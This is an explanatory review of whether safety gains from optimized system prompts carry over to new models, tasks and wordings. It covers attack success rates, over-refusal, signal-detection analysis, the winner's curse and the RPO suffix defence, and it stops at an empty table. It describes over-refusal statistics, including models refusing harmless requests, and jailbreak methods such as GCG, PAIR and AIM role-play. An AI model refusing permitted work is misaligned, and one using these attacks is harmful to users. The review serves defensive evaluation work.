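# How well safety gains from prompt optimization survive changes of model, task and wording

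## Safety prompts, prompt optimization and the changes they face

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer by continuing the text they are given. The company running the service usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. The system prompt sets the model's role, the tools it may use, the format of its answers and the requests it should refuse. Users normally never see it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a hierarchy of control with the model's developer at the top, then the business that deploys the model, then the user, whose instructions count only within limits that the user can't read or edit.

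System prompts can be long. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, gathered 407 of them from 62 vendors. For five Claude models they could set the version that Anthropic publishes beside a leaked one. The published texts average 3,080 words, about a third of them on safety policy. The leaked ones average 20,215 words, and safety takes up less than a tenth, because most of the text explains how to use tools. (An automatic classifier did the sorting, and a rough one: it got 35 of 48 test passages right.)

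A safety prompt is any text that someone adds to a model's input to make its behaviour safer. It can be a section of a system prompt or a single line. The experiments in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) included this one:

> You are a helpful assistant. Never provide harmful, unethical, or illegal information.

Lines like this change how models behave, but by very different amounts. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, put 100 harmful questions to eight small open models, sampled 20 answers to each, and counted a question as a failure if any answer complied. Mistral-instruct v0.1 failed on 65 questions with no safety prompt, 20 with the official prompt Meta wrote for its Llama 2 models, and 55 with only the first two sentences of that prompt. If the exact wording matters that much, and testing a new prompt takes far less compute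 than retraining a model, it makes sense to automate the search for better prompts.

### Searching for a better prompt

Prompt optimization is an automatic search for the prompt that scores best on a chosen measure over a set of examples. The search leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, state the goal in a general form, which looks like this with M standing for the model:

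$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \in Z} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\, r(M(p, x),\, y) \,\big]$$

Here x is an input, such as a user's request, and y is the right response to it. P is the distribution of the pairs (x, y), which reflects the mix of requests the developer expects. M(p, x) is the model's output given prompt p and input x. The function r scores that output against y; for safety work, r might be 1 when the model refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. 𝔼 denotes the average of r over P. Z is the set of prompts that the search may try, and arg max selects p*, the prompt in Z with the highest average score.

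No one can measure a prompt's average performance over every possible request, so prompt optimization uses a sample, sometimes a very small one. Zheng and colleagues, for example, tuned their safety prompts on 200 synthetic questions.

The search keeps both the model, M, and the mix of requests, P, fixed. It selects the best prompt found for that pair, without considering how well the prompt works with other models or mixes. Li and colleagues measured how much performance can drop on a different mix by tuning prompts for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo on DROP, a reading-comprehension test. A prompt tuned on questions with numerical answers scored 51.9 on questions of that type but only 20.1 on questions whose answer is a phrase. A prompt tuned on phrase questions scored 63.1 on those and 57.7 on numerical questions, which was better than the prompt tuned on numerical questions. The loss was therefore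 unequal between the two types, and it depends a lot on the choice of tuning examples.

### Text, odd tokens and vectors

Optimizers differ most in what they let Z contain. Many current ones use only ordinary sentences. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives transcripts of the system's attempts, with scores and written feedback, and proposes a revised instruction. If the revision beats the instruction it was based on in a small batch of examples, it joins a pool of candidates. The next round starts from a candidate that scores highest on at least one example, even if its average is not the best, because always choosing the candidate with the best average tended to get the search stuck. This process expanded a one-line starting prompt for writing search queries into a page of advice with headings.

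A readable prompt tuned on one model can be pasted into another and still improve its performance. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on the small open model Qwen3-8B, raising its average score over six tasks by 9.62 points. The same prompts raised the average for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 for prompts tuned directly on that model. This is encouraging, but the tasks involved skills such as maths and question answering, not refusing harmful requests.

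Other methods search over tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, without requiring the result to make sense. The jailbreak defences RPO and PAT produce such strings. An older example is AutoPrompt, which fills a string of fixed length one position at a time. It uses the model's gradients to shortlist tokens that make the right answers more likely, then keeps the one that does best on fresh examples. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, ran it on 15 models to extract facts from them. To ask where something is, a person would write "X is located in Y". For BERT-base, an early Google model, AutoPrompt produced "X contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in Y".

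BERT-base got 50.1% of facts right with the strange optimized strings and 34.8% with hand-written prompts. The same strings can be used with any other model, but whether they help depends on the model. Compared with hand-written prompts, they raised accuracy from 35.8% to 47.0% on the larger BERT-large but lowered it from 7.2% to 4.7% on GPT-2. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the strings that transferred best contained more real English words. In *RLPrompt* (2022), however, prompts that were often gibberish transferred from smaller models to larger ones with similar or better results.

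A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, before processing it. A continuous prompt is a short series of such vectors that the search adjusts directly, so they need not match any token in the vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues' method, DRO, starts from the vectors of a hand-written safety prompt and adjusts them so that the model's internal representations of harmful questions move towards refusal and those of harmless questions move away from it. On harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, average compliance across the eight models was 49.4% with no prompt, 10.3% with the Llama 2 prompt and 1.4% after tuning. When the researchers looked up the nearest real token to each tuned vector, they mostly recovered the original prompt word for word, so the changes that reduced compliance were too small to show in the text.

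They also ran a separate search for each of the eight models, which prompts made of vectors usually require. Hosted models generally accept only text. Even with full access, the vectors must be the length the new model expects, and a position in one model's vector space has no fixed meaning in another's. Rakotonirina and colleagues trained vectors that reached 48.25% on BERT-base and 0.01% on GPT-2. One workaround is to train a converter between the two spaces, as in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), but this takes extra work and requires access to both models.

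Closely related models are a partial exception. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple trained vectors for finding objects in images on Qwen3-VL-8B and loaded them unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B. The new model's average score rose from 9.9 to 10.7, which closed about 17% of the gap to the 14.7 that the vectors achieved on their original model. The vectors helped on 13 datasets and hurt on 7. They still did better on the new model than a plain-text description distilled from them. Text can be given to any model, but it may not preserve what made the vectors useful.

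### Attack success and over-refusal

A safety prompt has to withstand two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a document or web page, to redirect it. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) treats the two as distinct objectives, where success at one does not establish success at the other. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that obtain the harmful behaviour, so a lower rate is safer.

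An attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how the answers are judged and how many tries the attacker gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers looked at 50 of the final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but doesn't help a criminal either.

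The number of attempts matters because an attacker needs only one success. If each try works with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, that chance rises from 1% for one try to about 60% for 90. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the same plain harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak and at ordinary settings. A language-model judge rated at least one answer unsafe for half of the requests. A before-and-after comparison of a safety prompt is therefore worth little unless the judge, the attacks and the number of tries stay the same. The choice of test requests can also mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points to test sets whose "harmful" requests are not really harmful, so the ASR is high even before any attack.

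ASR alone would also give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, because it doesn't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, give the example of Llama-3-8B refusing to help a user create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech. They measured over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.03). Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless requests and complied with 29.7% of harmful ones. A study of a safety prompt therefore has to report both rates to show whether the prompt helped the model separate the two kinds of request or just made it refuse more. Discriminability measures the first effect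 and refusal criterion the second.

### What can change after tuning

Once a prompt is in use, M, P and p can all change.

A model shift is a change in M. The developer tuned the prompt on a source model and now runs it with a target model. The target may be another company's model, a new version of the source model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, trained further for a particular purpose.

A change in P is a distribution shift. One cause is new jailbreaks that the tuning set did not contain. Some will be adaptive attacks, which people design with knowledge of the defence. Keeping the prompt secret is weak protection against these, since 376 of the 407 prompts that Patsakis and colleagues collected were leaks or reconstructions. The task can also change, as when a company tunes a prompt on chat questions and then uses it in an assistant that reads email. Even small changes in users' wording count.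 *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines paraphrases that keep a request's harmless meaning but flip a model from answering to refusing.

A change in p is a rewording of the safety prompt, such as shortening it or placing it inside a longer system prompt. Vendors often rewrite their prompts. Across 12 dated releases of Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed from one release to the next. Such a release can change M and p together, in which case we can't tell which of them caused a later drop in safety.

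### Retained gain

To compare these cases it helps to have one number. Retained gain is the safety improvement in the new condition divided by the improvement in the condition where the prompt was tuned. With ASR as the measure:

$$\text{retained gain} = \frac{\text{ASR without prompt} - \text{ASR with prompt, in the new condition}}{\text{ASR without prompt} - \text{ASR with prompt, where tuned}}$$

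All the figures in this table are invented.

| Invented case | ASR, without → with prompt | Gain | Retained gain | Over-refusal, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60% → 10% | 50 points | – | 5% → 8% |
| Target A | 50% → 25% | 25 points | 50% | 5% → 8% |
| Target B | 5% → 0% | 5 points | 10% | 5% → 8% |
| Target C | 60% → 10% | 50 points | 100% | 5% → 40% |

Target A loses half of the gain. Target B is the safest model in the table, even though it keeps only 10% of the gain. It was already nearly safe without the prompt, so it could improve by only five points, and it improved by all five.

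Tests on real models by Zheng and colleagues show a similar pattern. The Llama 2 prompt cut harmful compliance from 65% to 20% on Mistral-instruct v0.1, and from 27% to 0% on v0.2. If we treat v0.1 as the source model, although nobody tuned the prompt on it, the retained gain is 27/45, or 60%, even though v0.2 ends up with no failures. Llama-2-chat is a more extreme case. It complied with none of the harmful questions with or without the prompt, so the gain is zero, and the prompt's visible effect was to raise refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

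Target C has the opposite problem. It retains 100% of the safety gain but now refuses two in five harmless requests. The measured cases are milder. On Orca-2, a Microsoft model, the full Llama 2 prompt reduced harmful compliance from 54% to 2%, and the two-sentence version reduced it to 3%. Measured by ASR, the short version therefore keeps 98% of the gain. Refusals of harmless questions rose from zero without a prompt to 4% with the full version and 9% with the short one. That difference is only five questions out of 100 and could partly be chance, but the retained gain would still be 98% if the difference were fifty.

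## What a safety prompt changes, and why its gain can shrink

A safety prompt that makes a model refuse more harmful requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too. When both rates rise, they don't show on their own how much of the change is better judgement and how much is just more caution.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for problems such as eyewitness identification, separates the two. Imagine that a model gives every request a score for how dangerous it looks, and refuses when the score passes a threshold. Unsafe requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces some mistakes. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The refusal criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the groups. The model need not literally compute such a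 score. The picture is useful because we can work out both numbers from refusal rates alone:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

H, the hit rate, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses. FA, the false-alarm rate, is the share of safe requests that it refuses, or over-refusal. The function z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A model that refuses at random has a d′ of 0, however often it refuses. A lower c means that the model refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe.

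*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single score can hide opposite errors. On When2Call, which tests whether models know when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models had about the same discriminability but very different criteria, so gemma-2-9b needs to call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

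### Eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied the same analysis to refusals. They wrote eight families of system prompt with different priorities. Answer prompts tell the model to favour direct help, Refuse prompts to favour declining unsafe requests, and Clarify prompts to favour asking about unclear ones. The other five tell it to rely on sufficient evidence, respect the hierarchy of instructions, ignore instructions inside quoted material, offer safe alternatives, or treat harmful text as material for analysis.

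Each family has prompts at three levels of clarity. "Be safety-first when responding" is a vague Refuse prompt. The explicit versions describe what to refuse, and the clearest level adds a fallback for doubtful cases, such as asking one question. Each level has three wordings, for 72 prompts in total. Ten open models answered the same 850 requests (600 unsafe and 250 safe) under every prompt, and three proprietary models answered a much smaller set. A small language model then labelled each response without seeing the request or the system prompt.

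To compare the influence of model, prompt family and clarity, Gupta and Tanwisuth used partial η². This takes the variation that one factor explains and divides it by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. A value of 0 means the factor makes no difference, and a value near 1 means that it swamps the noise. (The values for different factors needn't add up to 1.)

| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
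|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The model has by far the largest effect on both c and d′. The factors a prompt writer controls affect c much more than d′. Average c was .302 under Refuse prompts and .553 under Answer prompts, and all 13 models were more willing to refuse under the Refuse prompts. Clearer instructions also lowered c, from .506 for vague prompts to .363 for those with a fallback, while d′ barely changed (2.36 against 2.41).

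Prompt family had some effect on d′, but not the one a safety team would want. Answer prompts averaged 2.46, compared with 2.25 for Evidence prompts and 2.28 for Clarify prompts. Most other differences between families were not significant, and their direction varied from model to model. Differences between models were much larger, with d′ ranging from 0.98 for a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 70B to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

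That last figure should be read with caution because cost limited the three frontier models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5) to 28–30 requests each, which makes their positions in the ranking uncertain. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were unsafe. The pattern for prompts is more reliable than the ranking, since prompt family had a larger effect on c than on d′ in both sets of requests. The effects were .215 on c and .060 on d′ using only those 28 requests, and .360 and .063 for the ten open models on all 850.

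The definition of a refusal is a bigger problem, I think it's fair to say, than the sample size.

The analysis counts every response that isn't a plain refusal as a non-refusal, including a safe alternative or a clarifying question. A model that declines to help with a crime and suggests legal advice instead therefore counts as having missed an unsafe request. One human rater also checked the automatic labels on 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with 72 of them, including 18 of 21 for plain refusals but only 5 of 27 for safe help. So d′ here measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, which is not quite the same as how well the model recognises harm.

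The 72 prompts were also written by hand and not selected for high d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest scoring candidate prompts on d′ and c separately, but leave open whether a search could improve both.

### One prompt, different prices

The 13 models have an average d′ of about 2.4, and moving from Answer to Refuse prompts lowers c from about 0.55 to 0.30. Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c, so we can calculate how that move changes any model's refusal rates. Besides the average model, the table includes a weaker one, close to the weakest in the study, and a stronger one, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

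| d′ | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Extra over-refusal per point of safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 52% → 62% | 12% → 18% | 0.60 points |
| 2.4 | 74% → 82% | 4% → 7% | 0.36 points |
| 4.0 | 93% → 96% | 0.5% → 1.1% | 0.18 points |

The same shift in c causes over three times as much over-refusal per point gained in the weakest model as in the strongest. Retained gain doesn't measure this difference. Suppose a developer tunes the prompt on the middle model and counts every unsafe request that isn't refused as a successful attack. The prompt retains about 133% of its gain on the weak model, because more unsafe requests sit near the threshold there, and about 39% on the strong model, because few unsafe requests are left to catch. By that measure, the prompt appears to transfer best to the weak model, even though over-refusal per point gained is highest there.

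An optimizer that scores prompts only by ASR gives the same credit for lowering c as for raising d′. If Gupta and Tanwisuth's results carry over to optimized prompts, lowering c is much easier than raising d′, so the search will probably get much of its gain from extra caution.

The table optimistically assumes that the prompt moves c by the same amount on every model. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applied signal detection to models' judgements of texts, treats the criterion as a property of the model and prompt together. It also compared how much models shifted their answers in response to a base rate stated in the prompt. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, shifted by 6–51% of the study's benchmark. After instruction training, five of the six models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the benchmark, though some of this difference may reflect the larger scale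 of the trained models' log-odds. An update can therefore change how much the same sentence shifts a model's answers.

Models also differ in how readily they judge an action to be warranted. Dong and colleagues measured this criterion in 44 open models, using questions about whether a tool would improve a physical situation. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, scored +2.18 and −1.10 on the study's scale. The researchers could also shift the criterion by adding a direction to a model's internal activations, or by training the model to imitate a copy altered in that way, and the training did not significantly change discriminability. Accuracy then rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in models that had been too ready. Training on the correct answers did raise discriminability. Although these were not refusal tests, they suggest fairly directly that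 a safety prompt that pushes towards caution helps a model that is too permissive and hurts one that is already too cautious.

### Moving requests towards refusal

In 2024, Zheng and colleagues examined the internals of eight small open models to learn whether safety prompts help a model recognise harmful questions, or whether the model already recognises them and the prompt just makes it more likely to refuse. They paired harmful and harmless questions built on the same verb, such as how to capture a person against their will and how to capture precious moments on a family trip, because a model might otherwise separate the two groups by format or length.

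For each question, they recorded the hidden state of the last input token at the model's top layer, a vector of several thousand numbers from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these vectors varied most, and plotted the questions along them.

Harmful and harmless questions already fell into largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. Different safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions. Part of that movement was along what the researchers call the refusal direction, in which the model's measured probability of refusing rises. With the prompts added, the models refused more of the harmless questions.

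Moving both groups towards refusal without changing the gap between them is equivalent to lowering c while leaving d′ unchanged, which fits the behavioural results well. But the questions were unambiguous by design. Real jailbreaks often work by making a harmful request resemble a harmless one, so the clean separation in the plots may not hold for them.

### Directed Representation Optimization

Zheng and colleagues based their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), on this finding. The abbreviation usually stands for distributionally robust optimization, an unrelated way of preparing for the worst of several possible data mixes.

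The method starts by collecting hidden states for 200 questions, with and without three ordinary safety prompts. It compresses each state to four numbers and fits a logistic regression that predicts how often the model refuses. The result is a function f, which measures how far a question lies along the refusal direction. Next, the method turns a written safety prompt into vectors and adjusts them to reduce this loss:

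$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\,l \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big), \qquad \Delta = f(x_\theta) - f(x_0)$$

Here l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one. The hidden state is x₀ under the original prompt and x_θ under the adjusted vectors, so Δ is how far the question has moved towards refusal. The function σ maps Δ to a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as Δ grows for harmful questions and as Δ falls for harmless ones, so minimizing it pushes the two groups in opposite directions, which ordinary safety prompts don't do.

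The loss has two more terms. One keeps harmful and harmless questions distinguishable, and removing it made little difference. The other penalises changes to the rest of the hidden state. Without it, the models' win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

When tuning started from the Llama 2 safety prompt, average compliance on the MaliciousInstruct test set fell from 9.8% to 1.6%, and refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. Combining those refusals with the AdvBench results (10.3% compliance before tuning and 1.4% after) gives a rough d′ of 2.7 before and 4.3 after, with c staying close to zero. The calculation uses rates averaged over eight models, so it is only a guide, but the increase in d′ is clear. A tuned prompt can raise discriminability without changing the model's weights. Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding is about ordinary written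 prompts, not every input a model can be given.

The gain also carried over to GCG, a kind of attack absent from the tuning questions. GCG searches for a string of odd tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Under GCG attacks, the models complied with an average of 54.1% of requests with no safety prompt, 13.3% with the Llama 2 prompt and 3.1% with the tuned vectors. The attack wasn't adaptive, because the search for strings was run on Llama-2-chat and didn't target the tuned prompts.

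The training objective mattered for that result. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also tuned vectors on the same 200 questions with a conventional objective, which made good example responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Average compliance under GCG was 9.4%, but on Llama-2-chat it rose from zero with the untuned prompt to 27%, so tuning made that model less safe on attacks outside the training examples.

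The vectors need to be trained again for each new model. The refusal direction comes from one model's hidden states and its record of refusals, and the vectors were trained to shift questions along that direction through that model's layers. Retraining takes only 160 steps on two GPUs.

### Picking the best prompt exaggerates its gain

A measured gain can also shrink when the model, task and wording stay the same. Suppose a search tries many equally good prompts on the same set of attacks. Some will do better than others by chance, and the search picks the one with the lowest ASR. On new attacks, that prompt's ASR rises back towards its true level. Economists and statisticians call this the winner's curse.

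Luck can noticeably change a prompt's measured score. *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) gives the variance of a measured error rate as p(1−p)/n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of test items. For a prompt with a true attack success rate of 30% and 99 test attacks, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 4.6 percentage points. If many candidates have similar true rates, the differences between their scores will be mostly noise.

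We can put a limit on the damage. For a single prompt chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the chance of its score being too good by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). With K prompts, the chance that at least one of them is overrated by that much is at most K times as large. *Evolutionary Pre-Prompt Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) uses this second step, the union bound, to cover a prompt picked after seeing the scores. Setting the total chance equal to δ and solving for t gives:

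$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) chose a defence for each model from K = 220 candidates, using n = 99 attacks. With δ = 0.05, these values give t of about 0.21, so with 95% confidence the winning prompt's measured ASR is at most 21 percentage points below its true ASR.

This is a worst-case bound, not an expected error. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores, which occur when p is near 50%, and a good safety prompt should have an ASR well below that. The union bound also doesn't account for the similarity between candidates, which tend to succeed and fail on the same items. *K2P* (2026) proves that the average overrating is at most √(ln K/2n), or about 17 points here. The typical error may be much lower.

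Experiments give a better idea of the usual size. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions and solving school maths problems, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of items. They then tested the final instruction on 600 items that had played no part in the selection. With 16 selection items the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 items it was 1 to 5 points too high. For comparison, the formula with 80 candidates gives 48 and 12 points. (It doesn't strictly apply to these runs, since later candidates depended on earlier scores.)

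GEPA, the optimizer that revises prompts in plain language, showed the same problem. With 16 validation items, it reported an 18.8-point improvement on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions, but the real improvement was 1.2 points. On TREC, another sorting task, it reported a 38.8-point improvement, and the real one was 19.2. GEPA uses these reported scores internally to choose a prompt, while its published results came from separate test sets.

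How much of a measured gain could be luck depends on the number of candidates compared as well as the number of items. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026), two optimizers each showed a gain of 6 points on competition maths problems with the same DeepSeek model. SkillOpt, which edits a file of advice for the model, had made 20 comparisons on 50 problems. In a simulation where no candidate was truly better, the best of 20 typically appeared to gain 6.2 points. On new problems, SkillOpt's gain was only 0.4 points. GEPA had compared three candidates on 100 problems, where luck alone would typically produce a gain of 1.9 points. On new problems, it still raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8%.

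None of these tasks involved refusing harmful requests, but the statistics of counting successes and failures are the same. Luck in the source model's gain also distorts retained gain, because the source gain is the denominator. On the invented Target A, the prompt cut ASR by 25 points after cutting it by 50 on the source model. If 10 of those 50 points were luck, the true source gain was 40 points and the retained gain is 63%, not 50%, so part of the apparent transfer loss comes from overestimating the source gain. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) provides a real baseline. Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 on new ones, a retained gain of about 66% with the same model, task and prompt.

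The simplest remedy is to test the starting prompt and the chosen one on items that the search never used. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 such items removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

For developers who want a guarantee, it matters how the search produced its candidates. The bound above assumes that the developer fixed the list of K prompts before seeing any scores on the test items. An optimizer such as GEPA writes new candidates based on how earlier ones scored, so its prompts can become fitted to those items. The bound still holds if K counts every possible prompt, as in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023), because that set includes whatever prompt the search finds. But for prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000,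 the bound with 99 items then exceeds 100 points, which is uninformative, and getting it back down to 21 would take about 2,500 items.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, offer two more practical procedures for guardrails, here language models whose system prompt tells them to block or allow each request. One generates N prompts from training data, freezes the list, then tests the prompts on separate attacks. It divides the permitted chance of error by N and keeps the prompts whose missed-attack rate is below the target even at the top of the resulting confidence interval. Of these, it picks the prompt that allows the most harmless requests. With b harmless test requests, the chosen prompt's rate of allowing them is within √(2 ln(2N/δ)/b) of the best rate on the certified list. This margin is wider than the one above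 because the test can both overestimate the chosen prompt's rate and underestimate the best prompt's.

The other procedure gives the search only limited feedback from its test results. It checks each new prompt on the training data first and tests it on the protected attacks only if it passes. It then returns a restricted answer, rounded if the results on the two sets disagree. Each disagreement uses up part of a fixed allowance, and the search stops when none is left. Both guarantees apply to new requests drawn from the same distribution and judged by the same model.

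## Two optimized jailbreak defences and how far they carry

The guarantees for tuned guardrails hold only while attacks keep coming from the same distribution, and attackers have every reason to change it. In 2024, two teams tried to prepare safety prompts for such changes by optimizing them against an attacker. Their methods, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), borrow from adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool by training them on inputs designed to fool them. RPO and PAT adjust a short string of tokens instead of the model's weights. Both cut many attack success rates (ASRs) to almost zero in their first tests, but later results are much more mixed.

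### How RPO tunes a suffix

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, assume an attacker who can keep trying different jailbreaks until one works. The attacker can change anything in the input except the system prompt and some special formatting tokens. RPO looks for a suffix, a string that the developer adds after the user's message, that makes the model refuse even under the most effective jailbreak:

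$$\min_{s}\; \mathcal{L}^{\text{safe}}\big(a^{*}(x),\, s\big), \qquad a^{*} = \arg\min_{a \in A}\; \mathcal{L}^{\text{adv}}\big(a(x),\, s\big)$$

Here x is a harmful request, a is a jailbreak from the set A, a(x) is the request with the jailbreak applied, and s is the suffix. Both losses are negative log probabilities. The adversarial loss, 𝓛^adv, is small when the model is likely to comply, and the safe loss, 𝓛^safe, is small when it is likely to refuse. The right-hand side gives the strongest jailbreak against the current suffix, and the left-hand side gives the suffix that best resists it.

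Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective. In a strict minimax problem, the attacker would choose the jailbreak that maximizes the defender's loss, but here the attacker minimizes a separate loss. The difference hardly matters when every answer either complies or refuses, but it can matter when a jailbreak produces something else, such as a cheerful answer with no harmful content.

The search alternates between choosing a jailbreak and editing the suffix. It adds the current suffix to each harmful request, tries several jailbreaks, and keeps the one with the lowest adversarial loss. To edit the suffix, it uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, as in AutoPrompt, here 256 for each position. It then computes the actual loss for a random sample of 64 swaps and makes the best one. The search runs for 500 steps and chooses the jailbreak again every 50 steps.

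Zhou and colleagues tuned a 20-token suffix on Llama-2-7B, using 25 requests from AdvBench and three kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR and hand-written prompts from the website Jailbreak Chat. GCG searches for strings of odd tokens. In PAIR, a second language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and tries again. The most popular of the hand-written prompts asks the model to play an amoral character called AIM. The search regenerated the GCG and PAIR attacks with the current suffix in place, so the suffix was tuned against attacks aimed at it. But selection happened only once every 50 steps, so the search included only about ten rounds of these attacks.

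### From JailbreakBench to HarmBench

In its first tests, on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the suffix cut PAIR's ASR on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%, even though the search for it had used only Llama-2-7B. On Vicuna-13B, an older chat model built on Llama, PAIR's ASR fell from 82% to 16%. GCG's ASR fell to zero on all six models tested.

Retained gain is not very useful for comparing these figures with the source model, because Llama-2-7B already resisted most of the attacks. The suffix cut PAIR's ASR on Llama-2-7B by only 4 points, from 4% to 0%, so dividing GPT-4's 44-point gain by that figure gives a retained gain of 1,100%.

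The hand-written role-play prompt was harder to stop. Its ASR on Vicuna fell only from 79% to 70%, although it was among the attacks used for tuning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna had too little safety training to respond to the suffix. The choice of Llama-2-7B as the source model may also have contributed. The role-play prompt never worked on that model, so a search that keeps only the most effective jailbreak may rarely have selected it.

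HarmBench, a larger collection with 400 harmful behaviours, gave a very different picture. PAIR's ASR on GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2%, and the average over six attacks from 19.2% to 15.7%. If we treat JailbreakBench as the condition the suffix was tuned for, since its three attacks came from there, the retained gain for PAIR is:

$$\frac{33.8 - 31.2}{50 - 6} = \frac{2.6}{44} \approx 6\%$$

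The model and the suffix are the same in both tests, and PAIR was one of the tuning attacks, so neither a new model nor a new kind of attack can explain the drop. However, HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text and requests that refer to a supplied context, and neither kind was among the 25 tuning requests. The two benchmarks also use different attack prompts and automatic judges. PAIR succeeded less often on HarmBench even without the suffix, so a perfect defence could have gained only 33.8 points there, a retained gain of 77%. That accounts for only a small part of the difference, because the suffix stopped 88% of the successful PAIR attacks on JailbreakBench and 8% on HarmBench. The published figures don't show how much of the rest came from the requests and how much from the scoring.

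HarmBench also allows a cleaner comparison between models, since the benchmark stays fixed and Llama-2-7B has more room to improve. The table gives the ASR without and with the suffix, and the share of otherwise successful attacks that the suffix stopped. The last column averages the four attacks that the search did not use. AutoDAN evolves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, TAP is a branching variant of PAIR, Few-Shot generates attacks from earlier examples, and PAP uses persuasion.

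| Model | GCG | PAIR | Four new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
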